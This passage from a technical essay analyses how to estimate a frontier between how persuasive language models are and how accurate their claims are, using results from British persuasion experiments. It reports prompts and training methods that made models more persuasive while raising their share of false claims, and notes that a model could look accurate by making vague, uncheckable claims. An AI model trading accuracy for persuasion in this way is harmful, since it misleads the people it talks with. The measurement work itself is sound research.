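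Opponents of the limit might call such a model biased, while supporters might reply that it was only reporting the evidence. Accuracy scores can't resolve this dispute, because the arguments on both sides could score 100%. When the model argues against the limit, a developer could give it better research or let it argue openly from values. Forcing the two persuasion effects to be equal would be harder to defend, since it could mean leaving true facts out of one side's case or allowing false claims in the other's.

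## Estimating the frontier from data

To draw a real frontier, researchers need persuasion and accuracy scores for the same models, on the same topics and with similar listeners. The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide the largest set of such scores from human listeners, but those scores come from prompting and persuasion-only methods, not from training for persuasion and accuracy together.

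### From scores to points

Each combination of model and prompt is one point on a graph of persuasion against claim accuracy. The table shows eight points from the third experiment, with 95% margins of error. "Other" is the average over the seven prompts that didn't ask for many facts. The older GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and the newer one from March 2025.

| Model | Prompt | Persuasion effect (points) | Claim accuracy | Dominated? |
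|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older GPT-4o | Other | 8.5 ± 0.6 | 89.5% ± 0.8 | No |
| Older GPT-4o | Information | 10.4 ± 1.2 | 84.4% ± 1.3 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 10.5 ± 0.6 | 82.0% ± 0.7 | No |
| Newer GPT-4o | Other | 11.8 ± 0.6 | 78.3% ± 0.7 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 15.5 ± 1.4 | 72.2% ± 1.3 | No |
| Newer GPT-4o | Information | 15.4 ± 1.4 | 62.1% ± 1.4 | Yes |
| Grok-3 | Other | 9.0 ± 0.9 | 73.2% ± 1.3 | Yes |
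| Grok-3 | Information | 11.8 ± 2.0 | 44.9% ± 2.4 | Yes |

The five points that remain after removing the dominated ones form the estimated frontier. But GPT-4.5 with the other prompts is on it only because it was 0.12 points more persuasive than the older GPT-4o with the information prompt, which was more accurate. The margins of error are much wider than that, so the odds that GPT-4.5 belongs there are only slightly better than even. GPT-4.5 also drops off the frontier if the researchers assume that people who left before giving a final opinion did not change their minds, because its effect then falls to 10.05 and the older GPT-4o's to 10.18.

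Labeling each point as on or off the frontier hides this uncertainty. It is better to resample the participants with replacement, recalculate the frontier, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of these frontiers that include a point shows how secure its place is.

The margins in the table are slightly too wide for judging which points dominate others. The researchers compared every model with the same control group, so an error in that group's average shifts all the persuasion effects equally and doesn't change their order.

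### Summarizing a frontier with an area

Researchers often reduce a frontier to one number, the area that its points dominate (also called the hypervolume). Each point dominates a rectangle that contains every result that is worse on both measures, and the area is the total that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With the frontier points in order of increasing persuasion *p*<sub>i</sub> and decreasing accuracy *a*<sub>i</sub>, it is

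$$\text{area} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_i - p_{i-1})(a_i - a_0), \qquad p_0 = 0$$

where *a*₀ is the lowest accuracy that earns any credit. With *a*₀ at 50%, GPT-4.5's two points cover 10.49 × 32.03 + 5.02 × 22.18, or about 447.

Removing a doubtful point from the frontier changes the area little. The five frontier points cover an area of 524, and removing the point for GPT-4.5 with the other prompts lowers this by only 0.4. However, the choice of *a*₀ can change which model looks best, as the areas for each model's two points show.

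| Model | Area with no minimum accuracy | Area above 50% | Area above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1,223 | 447 | 137 |
| Newer GPT-4o | 1,147 | 378 | 99 |
| Older GPT-4o | 919 | 400 | 193 |
| Grok-3 | 785 | 209 | 29 |

With no minimum accuracy, the older GPT-4o comes third, but above 70% it comes first. The minimum is a value judgement about how much inaccuracy is tolerable, so researchers should choose it before seeing the results and report the points as well as the area.

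### How many people it takes to separate two points

To detect a true difference δ between two groups with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their scores. For a difference of 1 point and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 6,300 people per group. Halving the difference would quadruple the number.

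Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the noise by adjusting for each participant's initial opinion. Their standard errors imply a remaining standard deviation of about 15.4 points, which lowers the required sample to roughly 3,700 participants per group.

Accuracy can be harder to measure than persuasion. The Llama chats in the second experiment contained few claims, so one false claim could change a chat's score a lot. The standard errors imply that the chats' scores had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, so detecting a difference of 1 percentage point would take about 12,700 scored chats per group.

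Showing that one model dominates another normally requires a clear difference in both persuasiveness and accuracy. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting each difference and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of detecting both.

The third experiment tested four models with eight prompts, with or without reward-model selection, and with or without personal information. The 128 combinations averaged 139 chats each, enough to distinguish two combinations only if they differed by about 5 points or more. The researchers could measure smaller effects of individual features because they randomized each feature separately. Every chat contributed to the estimate for every feature, so each estimate used thousands of chats.

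### Why the best points look too good

If all 128 combinations were equally persuasive, their measured effects would still differ by chance, with a standard error of about 1.3 points each. The highest measured effect would be about 3.4 points above the truth on average, so a researcher who reported it as the most persuasive combination would be reporting mostly luck. When the true effects differ, the exaggeration is usually smaller but doesn't disappear.

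Selecting a frontier causes the same problem on two measures at once, because a point can reach the frontier through luck on either. If the 128 combinations were also equally accurate and the errors on the two measures were independent, about five would be undominated on average. The most persuasive of those five would be the least accurate, even though no trade-off existed. Undominated points slope downward by definition, so the slope alone isn't evidence of a trade-off. Evidence has to come from randomizing one feature, such as the prompt, and measuring its effect on both scores.

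Held-out data corrects the exaggeration. A researcher can split the participants in half, use one half to choose the frontier points, and estimate their persuasion and accuracy from the other half. A combination that scored well by chance in the first half is no more likely than any other to do so in the second. Splitting the data makes the margins of error larger, although the researcher can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the results.

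Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of this method to estimate how persuasive a model could be with every feature set for maximum effect:

1. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict opinion change from the model, prompt, training method and other features.
2. They predicted the result of each conversation with a forest that had not seen that conversation.
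3. They took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculated the persuasion effect that these had actually produced.

The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points. The selected conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, and the checker rated 30.0% of them inaccurate. For the average conversation, the figures were 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

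A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so this estimate can't be distinguished from the 15.5 points that GPT-4.5 reached with the information prompt. Accuracy was also similar, at 70.0% compared with 72.2%. The 500 conversations were the best predicted across the second and third experiments and part of the first, so they may come from several combinations.

Held-out data corrects for luck but not for errors that affect both halves of the data. If the checker wrongly rejects obscure claims, it will do so in the held-out conversations too.

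### Which changes improved both scores

The next table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy. The information prompt rows are differences between points in the earlier table, and the others are the researchers' own estimates.

| Change | Persuasion effect (points) | Claim accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the original training, open models | +1.83 | +5.02 |
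| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Information prompt, newer GPT-4o | +3.5 | −16.2 |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5 | +5.0 | −9.9 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Imitation training, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

Among open models trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points with 40% accuracy, while the largest moved them by 8.7 points with 74% accuracy. This pattern across models is compatible with a trade-off within each one, because a larger model could have a better frontier and still lose accuracy when it is prompted to give more facts.

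The two versions of GPT-4o show a large trade-off, with the newer one more persuasive but less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's additional training of the newer version, but OpenAI's methods aren't public, so the cause of the drop in accuracy is unknown. The accuracy and persuasion figures also come from slightly different sets of chats, because only the accuracy figure excludes chats that used the reward model. Without those chats, the newer version was 3.15 points more persuasive, not 3.50.

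The information prompt cut the newer GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 gained more persuasion from the same prompt and lost less accuracy. It lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy for each point of persuasion gained, while the newer GPT-4o lost 4.6. The accuracy lost per point of persuasion therefore depends heavily on the model, even when the prompt is the same.

Using the reward model to choose among drafts caused almost no measurable loss of accuracy for the commercial models, though a loss of up to about 1 percentage point is possible. This suggests that these models could become somewhat more persuasive without becoming less accurate, perhaps by choosing more relevant facts or explaining them better.

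### Combining the reward model with imitation training

The Llama rows of the table suggest that using the reward model and imitation training together could improve both scores. If their effects add, persuasion should rise by 2.58 points and accuracy by 2.67 percentage points.

The second experiment included this combination, using the reward model to choose among drafts from an imitation-trained model. The table shows the persuasion effects, in points, for both sizes of Llama.

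| Method | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation training | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Models that combined both methods were clearly more persuasive than the basic ones. The combination made the smaller Llama about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which moved people by 8.5 points in the same experiment.

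Hackenburg and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy figure for the combination, but their other results imply one. Let *N* be the average accuracy with neither method, *R* with the reward model, *I* with imitation and *C* with the combination. Each reported effect is an average of two comparisons:

$$\text{reward model} = \frac{(R-N)+(C-I)}{2}, \qquad \text{imitation} = \frac{(I-N)+(C-R)}{2}$$

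When these are added, *R* and *I* cancel and leave *C* − *N*, the difference between the combination and the basic models. The sum is therefore correct even if the two methods interact, as long as the four groups are similar in size. The groups were similar in size at recruitment, but chats without claims had no accuracy score, so the sum for accuracy is approximate. For persuasion, the supplement also allows a direct calculation, and both calculations give 2.58 points.

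The combination beat the basic models on both measures, by 2.6 points of persuasion and about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy (with a margin of error of roughly 1.3). The basic models were therefore inside the frontier, and improving on them did not require a reward for accuracy.

However, the gain in accuracy may not come from the training. The models without imitation training received one of the eight persuasion prompts at random, including the information prompt, while the imitation-trained models received no strategy instructions. In the same experiment, the information prompt lowered the older GPT-4o's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. If it lowered the Llama models' accuracy by as much, it could explain 1 or 2 of the 4.89 points. The other prompts may have mattered too, but the supplement doesn't give accuracy for each one. A fair test would give every model the same instructions.

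The combination also made about 1.6 more claims per chat, so listeners could hear more false claims even if a smaller share of its claims were false. For example, if the basic models made 5 claims per chat and 75% were true, they would make 1.25 false claims per chat, while the combination would make 1.47.

### How the frontier depends on the measure

The same conflict appears in the third experiment. The next table shows the estimated number of false claims per chat, which is the average number of claims multiplied by the share rated inaccurate. The last three columns show which points would be on the frontier if accuracy meant a high share of true claims, a low number of false claims, or a low share of uncheckable statements.

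| Model and prompt | Claims per chat | False claims per chat | True share | Few false claims | Few uncheckable statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older GPT-4o, other | 2.9 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older GPT-4o, information | 10.9 | 1.7 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4.5, other | 8.3 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newer GPT-4o, other | 9.4 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, information | 22.3 | 6.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
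| Newer GPT-4o, information | 27.8 | 10.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Grok-3, other | 13.0 | 3.5 | No | No | No |
| Grok-3, information | 35.3 | 19.4 | No | No | Yes |

The researchers didn't count uncheckable statements, so the last column is calculated as if every chat contained the same total number of statements. In that case, the chats with the most checkable claims have the smallest uncheckable share. Longer answers probably contained more statements of both kinds, which could change the order.

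Only GPT-4.5 with the information prompt is on all three frontiers. From the least to the most persuasive point on the first frontier, the share of true claims falls from 89.5% to 72.2%, while the number of false claims rises about twentyfold. The number of true claims also rises, from about 2.6 to 16. The share is more useful for judging how far to trust a typical claim, and the count of false claims is more useful for judging how much misinformation a model spreads.

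Grok-3 with the information prompt is on the frontier when measured by the share of claims that can't be checked, even though more than half of its claims were inaccurate. A model can score well on this measure by making checkable claims that are false, so it can only supplement a measure of accuracy. It is useful for detecting when a model replaces false claims with vague ones, which would improve its scores on both of the other measures.

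### When the same point moves

The margins of error cover chance differences between participants and conversations, but not changes in the models or the checker. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 was 56% accurate in the second experiment and 72% accurate in the third, which began a week after the second ended. Its persuasion effect barely changed, from 14.7 to 15.5 points. The older GPT-4o's accuracy with the same prompt rose from 73% to 84%. Both experiments drew on the same 697 positions, so the topics probably don't explain the change. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4.5, or the checker's web searches may have started to return different results.

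If both experiments were plotted on one graph, GPT-4.5 from the third would dominate GPT-4.5 from the second. The exchange rate for the information prompt also rose, from 0.25 to 0.51 points of persuasion gained per percentage point of accuracy lost. A developer who used the first figure to set the weight on accuracy could easily be off by a factor of two. Comparisons within one experiment are safer because all the models faced similar conditions.

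The checker could also distort comparisons within an experiment. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their average accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the checker's. But all 198 messages came from the older GPT-4o, so this doesn't show that the checker was equally reliable for the newer models. The information prompt also asked for new information that the listener was unlikely to know. Such claims are probably harder to confirm, so part of the measured drop in accuracy could come from claims being harder to check rather than being less accurate. Having people check a sample from each point on the frontier would help settle this.

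### Results from newer models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, compared newer AI models with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Across 18,978 conversations, the AI models were more persuasive than the human experts. They kept their advantage even after the experts had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said at key moments. The coached experts tied with an AI only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length.

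This fits the British finding that persuasion rises with the number of claims. It also suggests that an accuracy reward could reduce persuasion by making a model say less, even if none of the claims it removed had persuaded anyone.

The shape of the frontier may not carry over to newer models, though. The information prompt produced the most persuasive point on the frontier for GPT-4.5, but in the American experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, it made GPT-5 less persuasive than a plain prompt did. If it also makes GPT-5 less accurate, the plain prompt is better on both measures, and choosing between the two prompts involves no trade-off for that model.

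### Why data gives only an inner limit

When an experiment measures a model at 15.5 points of persuasion and 72% accuracy, the true frontier must pass through that point or lie beyond it. Measured points give only a lower bound on the frontier, because an untried method could always do better.

The margins of error make even this inner limit uncertain. A cautious estimate uses the lower end of both margins, which gives 14.1 points and 70.9% accuracy for GPT-4.5 with the information prompt. This estimate applies to British adults who took part in paid surveys and to the 697 positions in the experiment.

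An outer limit on the frontier has to come from theory, but the ceiling from the prosecutor example doesn't apply to questions of value, and many of the British topics were questions of value.

The true frontier is probably well outside the British points, because the methods behind them were optimized only for persuasion. Joint training helped in Wei and colleagues' simulated courtroom. A similar test with human listeners wouldn't require retraining a model. A developer could fact-check the drafts at each turn and have the reward model choose only among those that passed. Comparing this with the original method, on the same topics and with a different checker for the final scores, would show how much the accuracy requirement reduces persuasion.
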